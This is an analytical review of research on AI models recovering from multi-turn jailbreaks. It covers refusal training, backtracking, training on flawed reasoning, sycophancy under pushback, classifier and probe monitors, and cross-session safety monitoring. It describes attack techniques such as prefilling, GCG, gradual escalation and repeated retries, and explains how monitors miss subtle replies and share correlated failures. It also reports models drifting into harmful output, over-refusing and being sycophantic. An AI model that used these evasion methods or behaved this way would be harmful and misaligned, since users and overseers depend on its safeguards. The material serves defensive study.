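Take q = 0.5. After the first turn, 10% of conversations have drifted and none has done harm. In the second turn, half of that 10% return to normal, and a quarter of the other half, or 1.25% of all conversations, produce harmful output. Meanwhile another 9% drift. Repeating the calculation gives the share of conversations with any harmful output:

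| Chance of recovery per turn (q) | Within 10 turns | Within 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 22% |

Over ten turns, recovery is a powerful defence. A model that recovers half the time already avoids more than two thirds of the harm. Over a hundred turns, even a model that recovers nine times out of ten does harm in more than a fifth of conversations, because it keeps drifting and each drift is another chance to fail. (Opus 4.5's 91% is not an estimate of q. It comes from a test without attackers, and some of those conversations needed no recovery.)

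All of this protection comes from recovering before the harmful reply. If drifted conversations always recovered after producing harmful output but never before, 46% of conversations would still contain harmful output within ten turns, the same as with no recovery. The average number of harmful replies per conversation would fall from 0.87 to 0.51. That reduction matters for a user in distress but hardly at all if the user wanted one set of instructions.

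Even when a model corrects itself in its final answer, harmful text may already have reached users who can see a summary of its reasoning. In some of the Mythos 5 tests, including a few on child safety, that summary contained sensitive material that the final answer correctly left out.

The invented model also assumes that the chance of recovery, q, stays the same however long a conversation has been off course. The consistency pull suggests that q would fall over time. If a drifted conversation has a 50% chance of recovery at its first opportunity and none after that, the chance of harm within ten turns rises from 14% to 26%.

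An attacker can keep starting new conversations until one works. When q is 0.9, a single ten-turn conversation produces harmful output about 2% of the time, but 30 separate conversations give the attacker a 48% chance of at least one success. An ordinary user whose conversation drifts toward harmful output has no reason to keep trying, so a model that is fairly safe for that user can still be unsafe against a patient attacker.

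The figure of 48% assumes that failures are independent, which they probably aren't. An average recovery rate of 0.9 could come from a model that always recovers on nine requests out of ten and never on the tenth. The average chance of harm within ten turns would then be 4.6% instead of 2%. Retrying would never work on the nine, but on the tenth a single conversation would succeed 46% of the time, and at least one of five would succeed 95% of the time. An evaluation that reported only the average would not distinguish this model from one that recovers 90% of the time on every request. For an attacker who can choose what to ask, or who learns from others which requests work, the average matters much less than whether there are any requests on which the model never recovers.

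## Training models to recover

Refusal training teaches a model to open its reply with a refusal, but gives it almost no practice at stopping once it has started a harmful reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to both of the usual training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, and people don't naturally write replies that give the first step of a bomb recipe and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little feedback on what to do after one.

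Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models the researchers studied, began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Much of the model's safety comes from those few words. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

The chance of a harmful reply is a product of two factors:

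P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.7 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. Harmful replies fall from 63% to about 0.1%, and the model looks safe in any test that uses plain requests. But an attack that gets the model past the opening, for example by prefilling the reply, still succeeds 90% of the time. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShallowDefend* that a multi-turn attack gets past the opening without inserting any text, by steering the conversation until complying is the natural way to begin the next reply.

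### Turning back in the middle of a reply

The first attempts to lower the second factor date from 2024 and used models that are now long out of date. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse immediately. The other half, the reply began with the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learned to write the refusal from there. They also mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own original answers, to keep its behavior on other requests from changing.

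After the training, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when an attacker prefilled 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40 tokens. GCG, which attaches computer-generated strings to a request, still succeeded 18% to 19% of the time, down from 36.5% on one set of requests and 65.6% on another. The model's win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. This win rate measures general helpfulness and would not show whether the model had started to refuse acceptable requests.

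In these training examples, the refusal interrupts the harmful reply, sometimes straight after the first step of a recipe. In a conversation that has drifted, the bad reply is complete and the user has already responded to it, so the training gives no direct practice at retracting an earlier turn. A later method extends the training further into the reply, but not to later turns. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

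In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a special reset token when its reply turned unsafe, and then to start the reply again. The first attempt stayed in the model's context while it wrote the second, but the software removed everything before the token from the output, so the user received only the second attempt.

Supervised examples alone had little effect, and Llama-3-8B used the reset on only 0.2% of the safety test prompts. The researchers then added preference training with two kinds of pairs. One kind ranked a reply that went wrong, reset and ended safely above a reply that stayed harmful. The other ranked an ordinary safe reply above one that reset needlessly and then turned harmful. After this, the model reset on 49.9% of the prompts and gave unsafe replies to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same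 two stages of training without resets. (The abstract gives the starting rate as 6.1%, which doesn't match the paper's own table.)

Resetting on half of the prompts is a lot when the ordinary model was unsafe on only about 5%, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that some resets were false alarms. On these prompts, users would wait about a second longer for the first useful words, and the system's useful output fell by about 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks. These figures measure delay, not whether the second attempts were needlessly cautious.

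Zhang, Chi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the model's weights and tried to make the reset token unlikely at every point in the reply. This attack succeeded 21.0% of the time on Llama, compared with 73.0% without resets. AutoDAN succeeded more often, at 37.0%, even though it was not designed to defeat resets. When the model answered each ordinary test prompt ten times, it gave at least one unsafe reply to 16% of the prompts, compared with 66% without resets.

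A reset could be especially useful in a long conversation. If the software also leaves the discarded text out of the history, the next turn starts from a clean context. Shnaidman found that deleting bad material worked far better than disclaiming it. But a reset removes only text from the reply in progress, not anything the user received in earlier turns.

*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that a full reset is also wasteful when only one sentence in several pages is faulty. Its method goes back only as far as necessary and replaces the faulty part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and then the number of tokens to go back.

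In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) kept the whole reply and trained the model to correct itself partway through. They took 50,000 harmful requests and prepared six replies to each. One was safe throughout, one was harmful throughout, and the other four began harmfully and switched to a correction after roughly one, two, three or four fifths of the harmful text. Ranking earlier corrections above later ones gave 15 pairs per request, or 750,000 in all. In ten of the 15 pairs, even the preferred reply starts harmfully, but the other reply starts with the same words, so the comparison teaches the model what to do next without favouring the harmful start.

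To measure the effect, they prefilled 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful reply and checked whether the model changed course within the next 32 tokens. Before any training, the rate at which models did so ranged from 10.3% to 96.3% across ten models. Size did not reliably predict this rate, since Qwen2 changed course 85.5% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 18.2% with 72 billion. Training raised the rate from 61.6% to 83.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 85.5% to 86.9% for Qwen2 7B.

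Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the training notably strengthened resistance to jailbreaks holds for only two of the four attacks they tried. On Llama, the attack success rate fell from 71.0% to 38.6% for GCG and from 75% to 50% for CipherChat, which hides requests in code. It fell by only two points for AutoDAN (54% to 52%) and PAIR (10% to 8%). Scores on general tests changed little overall, and none of the listed tests measured over-refusal. The training also favors a reply that stops after four fifths of a recipe over one that finishes it, even though a correction that late still leaves the user with most of the recipe.

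### Practising on flawed reasoning

A reasoning model is better placed to recover because it can correct flawed reasoning before it starts its answer, but it does not do so reliably without training. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a 32-billion-parameter model continue from the first 200 words of a much less safe model's reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1%.

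Their training method, RECAP, uses such openings deliberately. It inserts reasoning from a model that tends to comply for some harmful requests, and from a model that refuses too readily for some acceptable requests that look risky. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model has to abandon the inserted reasoning to earn it. The table compares RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without the flawed reasoning. Higher is better in every row.

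| Model and test | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, harmful reasoning inserted | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Llama 8B, jailbreak prompts | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Llama 8B, helpfulness on acceptable requests | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Qwen 14B, harmful reasoning inserted | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Qwen 14B, jailbreak prompts | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Qwen 14B, helpfulness on acceptable requests | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

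Ordinary training made Llama refuse more acceptable requests. RECAP undid this, presumably because it also trained the model to override needless refusals. Scores on maths problems stayed about the same or improved slightly.

In training, Peng and colleagues got the best balance by inserting flawed reasoning into half of the harmful requests. Inserting it into all of them made the model worse at starting safely by itself. Inserting safe reasoning was worse than inserting nothing, because the model could get the reward just by following it. A model seems to need practice with failures to learn to recover from them.

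Peng and colleagues then let the attacker write the model's entire reasoning, and the trained models still answered safely 98.1% and 96.5% of the time. In another attack, the attacker waited for the model to correct itself, told it to ignore its reasoning so far, and inserted the bad reasoning again. After three rounds, the trained model still answered safely 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. All of these rounds took place within the model's output for a single request, with no new user message. The trained Llama model did less well against five attacks that worked through the prompt, giving unsafe answers 12% to 21% of the time.

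Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, object that another model's bad reasoning may not resemble a model's own mistakes, so their method collects the model's own. During training, a safety classifier cuts off the model's reasoning at the first unsafe point. The model later resumes from that fragment and earns a reward if it ends safely.

On jailbreak prompts, Qwen3-8B was safe 95.1% of the time after this training, 82.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 80.2% after RECAP. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed examples of flawed reasoning help stronger reasoning models less. But Peng and colleagues found that RECAP raised the smaller Qwen3-4B from 80.7% to 90.7% on a benchmark of the same name. The two teams used different training data, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, so the question is still open.

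Their hardest test is also the closest to an escalation attack. It gradually introduces a harmful aim into otherwise harmless reasoning, so no single step looks like the point where the reasoning went wrong. The two models tested never recovered before training. They recovered in 2.0% and 10.5% of cases after RECAP, and in 23.5% and 37.0% after practising on their own mistakes. That is a big improvement, but both models still failed most of the time. Training increased over-refusal little or not at all. The share of acceptable requests answered rose for two of the three models trained and fell from 98.8% to 96.4% for the third. These tests again measured recovery within a reply, not across turns.

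### Training on whole conversations

Several training methods from 2025 and 2026 target multi-turn attacks. *MTSA* (2025) trains an attacking model and its target in alternating rounds, with a reward that takes later turns into account. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains one model to play both attacker and defender, with each role adapting to the other. The attacks were 17.8% more varied than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The resulting models were more robust across 14 single-turn and multi-turn benchmarks than models trained on a fixed set of attacks. However, someone who studies the finished model may still find a weakness that the attacker missed during training.

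Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, try to get multi-turn safety from single-prompt training data. They first prove that success on single prompts does not by itself guarantee safety over multiple turns. Two models can have the same training loss while, over T turns, one gives T harmful replies and the other gives none. To derive a guarantee, they assume, among other things, that a harmful aim carries about the same risk in a conversation as in a direct request. This assumption is doubtful for escalation attacks, since Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes rated the same reply as less harmful when more of the conversation came before it.

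Across five open models and seven multi-turn attacks, attacks succeeded 29.0% of the time on average with this method, compared with 52.8% for previous methods. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 1.23 points, but these benchmarks test knowledge and common sense, so they don't measure whether the models refused acceptable requests more often.

Multi-turn training usually increases over-refusal. *X-Boundary* (2025) found that adding multi-turn attacks to the training data lowered attack success but made over-refusal worse. Adding more examples of acceptable requests that looked risky reduced over-refusal, but attack success then rose sharply. *X-Boundary* achieved a better balance by also changing the training objective.

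Ma and colleagues compared several methods on the same training data, which makes their results easier to interpret. In their own method, the model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. They built each training conversation from a request they knew to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule could check the decision. A second version also let the model redirect the user, and used another model to judge the reply. The table gives the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the share of acceptable requests refused on a standard test:

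| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, safe | Llama 3.1 8B, over-refusal | Qwen3 8B, safe | Qwen3 8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 38.4% |
| X-Boundary | 86.3% | 16.8% | 64.6% | 18.8% |
| Instruction to decide first, no training | 66.3% | 8.0% | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| Decision trained with a rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |
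| Decision trained with a judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 87.6% | 16.8% |

MTSA and X-Boundary rank in opposite order on the two models, so a result on one model is weak evidence of how good a method is in general. On Qwen, only telling the model to decide first gave more than half the improvement of training with the rule. Compared with no added defence, the instruction and the rule-based training together doubled over-refusal on Llama and more than tripled it on Qwen. On a second over-refusal test, both trained versions of Llama refused at least half of the acceptable requests, up from 30%.

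Ma and colleagues kept attacks written by people out of the training data, and these remained the hardest. Llama was safe in 38.0% of them before training and in 58.5% or 71.1% afterwards, depending on the version. As with fine-tuning against many-shot attacks, the protection is weaker outside the range the training covers.

Ma and colleagues reward only the last turn because they consider the earlier turns of an attack innocuous. This trains the model to recognise when a conversation becomes harmful. It gives the model little practice at recovering after it has helped, because the earlier replies mostly contain nothing to take back. Recognising the harmful turn is probably the more valuable skill, but a model will sometimes miss it. To find out what the model does then, researchers would have to continue the conversation after the harmful reply, as Jamil and Schmitt did.

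Each training conversation also has a fixed label, so the model never has to revise its opinion of a user, although real users sometimes give it good reason to. *Useless but Safe?* tested the opposite kind of recovery, in which a model first refuses a suspicious-looking request and the user then explains a harmless purpose. In their first replies, 14 models provided only 10.5% to 37.6% of what these users legitimately needed. By the end, 13 of them had provided more than they did when told the purpose at the start, although some gave up a disproportionate amount of safety. A model trained to be firmer could easily lose some of this ability to yield when the user is right, and a test with single messages would not detect the loss.

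### Holding a position when the user pushes back

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training against a milder problem, sycophancy, and a test that spans multiple turns. The company examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for advice about their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not.

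Relationship conversations had both more sycophancy and more pushback (21% of conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere). Based on the published shares, this could explain only about one of the nine percentage points of difference. The figures still don't prove that pushback causes sycophancy. For example, people who push back may have described their situation in a more one-sided way from the start.

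Anthropic identified how users pushed back, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship scenarios around these patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic used these scenarios in training Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

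It then had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, much as in its 2025 recovery tests. Both new models were significantly less sycophantic than their predecessors, both on relationships and across personal guidance overall. This test is the source of the finding that sycophancy in relationship guidance halved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Contrary to the reading in the previous section, that finding is therefore evidence about reversing sycophancy as well as avoiding it.

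Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement. Model generations also differ in many other ways, and Anthropic had no otherwise identical model trained without the synthetic scenarios for comparison. The choice of test conversations may also favour the newer models, because earlier models had been sycophantic in them. If Opus 4.6 was one of those earlier models, the test includes some of its known failures.

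Nobody in these conversations was trying to extract harmful material, and the users had written their messages to an older model, so they could not adapt to the new one's replies. The grader also treated maintaining a position under challenge as a good sign. That makes sense for advice based on one side of a quarrel, but a user who pushes back may be right. A lower sycophancy rate could therefore reflect either better judgement or stubbornness. In one of Anthropic's examples, Opus 4.7 seems to show better judgement. A user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy, and Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pushback. Opus 4.7 answered that the messages themselves were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

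## Protection from outside the model's own replies

A model's check on its own reply can fail for the same reason the reply did, because both depend on the same conversation. An outside checker may avoid this by reading the reply without the conversation, or by judging the conversation against a fixed standard. A classifier, for example, applies the same test to every conversation and has no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with.

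A checker that reads only the model's reply lacks the conversation history, so it can miss that a paragraph about medication doses is harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. A checker can distinguish these cases if it reads the whole conversation, but then the user's messages may influence it too.

Prompted self-checking, reminders, activation capping and safety instructions in a system prompt also come from outside the model, but they still rely on the same model, with the same history in its context, to write a better reply. Anthropic found that safety instructions in a system prompt also helped Claude Opus 5.

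### When two checks fail together

Suppose self-correction misses 10% of harmful replies and an outside checker misses 5%. If the two fail independently, both miss 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If the checker misses only replies that self-correction also misses, both miss 5%, and self-correction adds nothing to the checker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same error rates to illustrate this tenfold range. In general,

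P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[ p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%, five times the rate for independent checks.

Two checks can have correlated failures even if they have nothing in common, because some replies are harder to judge than others. Suppose one harmful reply in ten is subtle, and each check misses half of the subtle ones and 1% of the rest. Each check then misses 5.9% overall. Multiplying these two rates gives about 0.35% for replies that both checks miss, but the real figure is 2.5%. Escalation attacks probably produce many subtle replies, so an outside checker tested on blatant requests will seem to add more protection than it does.

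A developer could try to reduce the correlation by choosing a checker from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims, and used probes to read the models' judgements from their activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the checker's accuracy mattered much more than its family. The study didn't use conversations, so it didn't measure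 how much a fresh context would help. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's text.

### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) judged the user's prompt and the model's reply separately. These classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a harmful reply can look innocent without the request it answers. They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the preceding conversation as the model writes it, and can stop the reply partway through.

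They then made the system cheaper by screening everything with a smaller classifier first, and later with a probe on the model's activations. People tried to break each version by finding a single strategy that would extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a success if it worked on at least six:

| System | Successful attacks per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused | Extra computing cost (first system = 100) |
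|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The success rates are rough because so few attacks succeeded. The exchange classifier let through 2 attacks in 226,000 attempts, and at the first system's rate we would expect about 4. The testers also weren't using gradual escalation in particular, so the table doesn't show how well the classifiers would stop it.

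Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but reading the conversation can't explain most of the improvement, because their own version of the older design already had a rate of only 0.073%.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one refusal in 2,000 queries. If refusals were random, about 1% of 20-turn conversations would contain one. In practice, most refusals probably affect people who ask about chemistry or biology, and some refusals are correct.

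The final system saves money because the probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, but the classifier can't catch anything the probe doesn't pass on. If the probe misses 1% of harmful replies and the classifier misses 5% of those it receives, the system misses about 6%. The 0.5% in the earlier example holds only if both checks examine every reply.

The probe is also less independent of the model than the classifier is, because it reads the model's activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a long Crescendo conversation made harmful replies look harmless to probes on a small Llama model. Anthropic's probe might do better because it was trained on whole exchanges labelled for harm, but gradual drift in the conversation could still affect it. However, its scores were less correlated with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with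 each other, and combining the probe with the external classifier worked better than using either alone.

Google DeepMind tested classifiers on escalation more directly. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their test set included artificial conversations that became malicious over several turns, and similar ones that stayed harmless throughout. The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks missed, and the last three the share of harmless material flagged:

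| Classifier | Single messages, missed | Escalating conversations, missed | Very long prompts, missed | Ordinary requests, flagged | Harmless security questions, flagged | Harmless security conversations, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| The researchers' chosen probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
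| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% |

All four missed more attacks in escalating conversations than in single messages. The averaging probe did worst because harmless text dilutes the signal. The chosen probe takes the highest score from any short stretch of text. This solved most of the problem for long prompts but much less of it for conversations.

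The false alarms could be a serious nuisance for people who work in security. If one security conversation in 100 is an attack, then out of 1,000 conversations Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch eight or nine of the ten attacks and wrongly flag about 195 harmless conversations. The researchers deliberately made the harmless test conversations resemble attacks, so harmless conversations in real use would probably cause fewer false alarms. The percentages in the last column are imprecise, since they are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations.

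Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This is sensible when nearly all users are harmless, but it means accepting more missed attacks. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only when a probe's result was inconclusive gave slightly fewer weighted errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

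A well-trained classifier that judges messages individually can evidently stop more attacks than a weaker one that reads the whole conversation. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, now an old model. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. Three classifiers that judged messages individually reduced this to between 40.4% and 48.1%, while two detectors designed to follow the conversation reduced it only to 50.2% and 54.2%.

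### OpenAI's safety summaries

A warning sign may also come from an earlier conversation, which is not in the model's context. OpenAI introduced safety summaries for such cases in May 2026. These are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a separate model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, currently suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much history to include and how long to take the note into account.

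OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the notes, for example by calming a situation or leaving out dangerous details. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The gains of 50% and 16% mentioned at the beginning were for long single conversations. Since OpenAI presents the notes as a way to connect separate conversations, those gains presumably came mostly from training the model to interpret context better.

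OpenAI doesn't give the rate before or after the update for any of the four figures. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, which would still leave most users in such situations with a poor response. A rate can't exceed 100%, so one that grew by half must have started at 67% or less, and at least a third of those test conversations got something other than the intended response before the update. (If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting rate was 50% or less.) In October 2025, OpenAI had estimated over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations, so the new tests were probably much harder.

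In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score matters more, because an error in a note can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later, unrelated conversation. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention whether users can read or correct the notes.

OpenAI also compared ordinary chats with and without the notes and found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred. But ordinary chats would include few of the cases where over-refusal is most likely, such as when a person who wrote about a terrible week later asks about drug interactions for a nursing exam.

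The notes could help with the weakness Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 5, which recognised early distress but didn't always act on it later. Protection still depends on the models' judgement, because the note-writing model has to recognise a warning sign and ChatGPT has to decide what it means for the current request.

### Harmful aims that span several sessions

Some harmful aims can't be detected from any one conversation, however good the classifier. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic had made a similar point in 2025 about Claude's ability to operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could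 be part of testing the site or of defrauding advertisers. Anthropic therefore summarizes each interaction first, so that it can look for patterns across many of them.

Monitoring across sessions could also limit an attacker who keeps starting new conversations, which in-context self-correction can't do because no single context contains the pattern. In the invented example in the section on recovery rates, the attacker still had a 48% chance of success over 30 conversations against a model that recovered nine times out of ten. If monitoring had a 10% chance of exposing the attacker after each conversation, and exposure ended their access for good, that chance would fall to about 18%, though the success rate per conversation would stay the same.

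This kind of monitoring requires someone to store the conversations. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for its most capable models, including Fable 5.2. Automated systems review the stored text, and Anthropic then deletes it unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it. Many businesses had been used to zero data retention, where the provider stores nothing after processing a request. Banks and healthcare companies in particular may have legal duties that make it difficult to let a provider store their data.

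Both companies are trying to reduce the loss of privacy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes similar storage in the customer's cloud account, with alerts sent to the customer's staff. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention.

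Neither announcement gives detection or false-alarm rates, so we can't tell how much protection the loss of privacy brings. The new arrangements mainly protect the company that buys the service. If an employee's conversation triggers an alert, the employer, rather than Anthropic, may read it. Axios notes that people with ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions don't benefit either, because OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to them.

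### Rewriting, interrupting and ending

Unlike a classifier, Gong and colleagues' defence, D-Judge, rewrites the model's replies to mislead automated attacks. Many of these attacks have a judge model score each reply and use the score to choose the next message. D-Judge keeps the meaning of the replies but makes them look more harmful to that judge. The scores then misrepresent how well the attack is going, and the attacker may stop early because the judge reports success. D-Judge reduced the average success rate of the five attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%.

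That is a large effect, but D-Judge doesn't correct harmful replies. Its rewrites preserve their meaning, so it helps only if the model hasn't produced one yet. It also doesn't help users in distress, because their next message doesn't depend on a score. Gong and colleagues report that scores on a general conversation test fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, while instruction-following hardly changed. The conversation test may exaggerate the loss because it also relies on a judge model. Rewriting adds delay, and ordinary users would receive replies that the software had deliberately made to look worse.

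In spoken conversations, users hear a reply as the model produces it. OpenAI runs checks on its GPT-Live voice models throughout these conversations. When the checks detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a safety message or offer support resources. This may stop a harmful answer before the user has heard much of it. But the earlier conversation stays in the model's context after an interruption, so the model may produce a similar reply at the next turn.

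Some Claude models can also end a conversation. Anthropic introduced this feature in its chat apps in 2025 as a last resort against persistently harmful or abusive users. Ending a conversation stops it without correcting it. It would also be a poor response to someone at risk of suicide, and Anthropic instructed Claude not to use the feature when a person might be about to harm themselves or others. The feature also depends entirely on the judgment of the model in the conversation, so it can't be relied on when that model has drifted too far to detect a problem.
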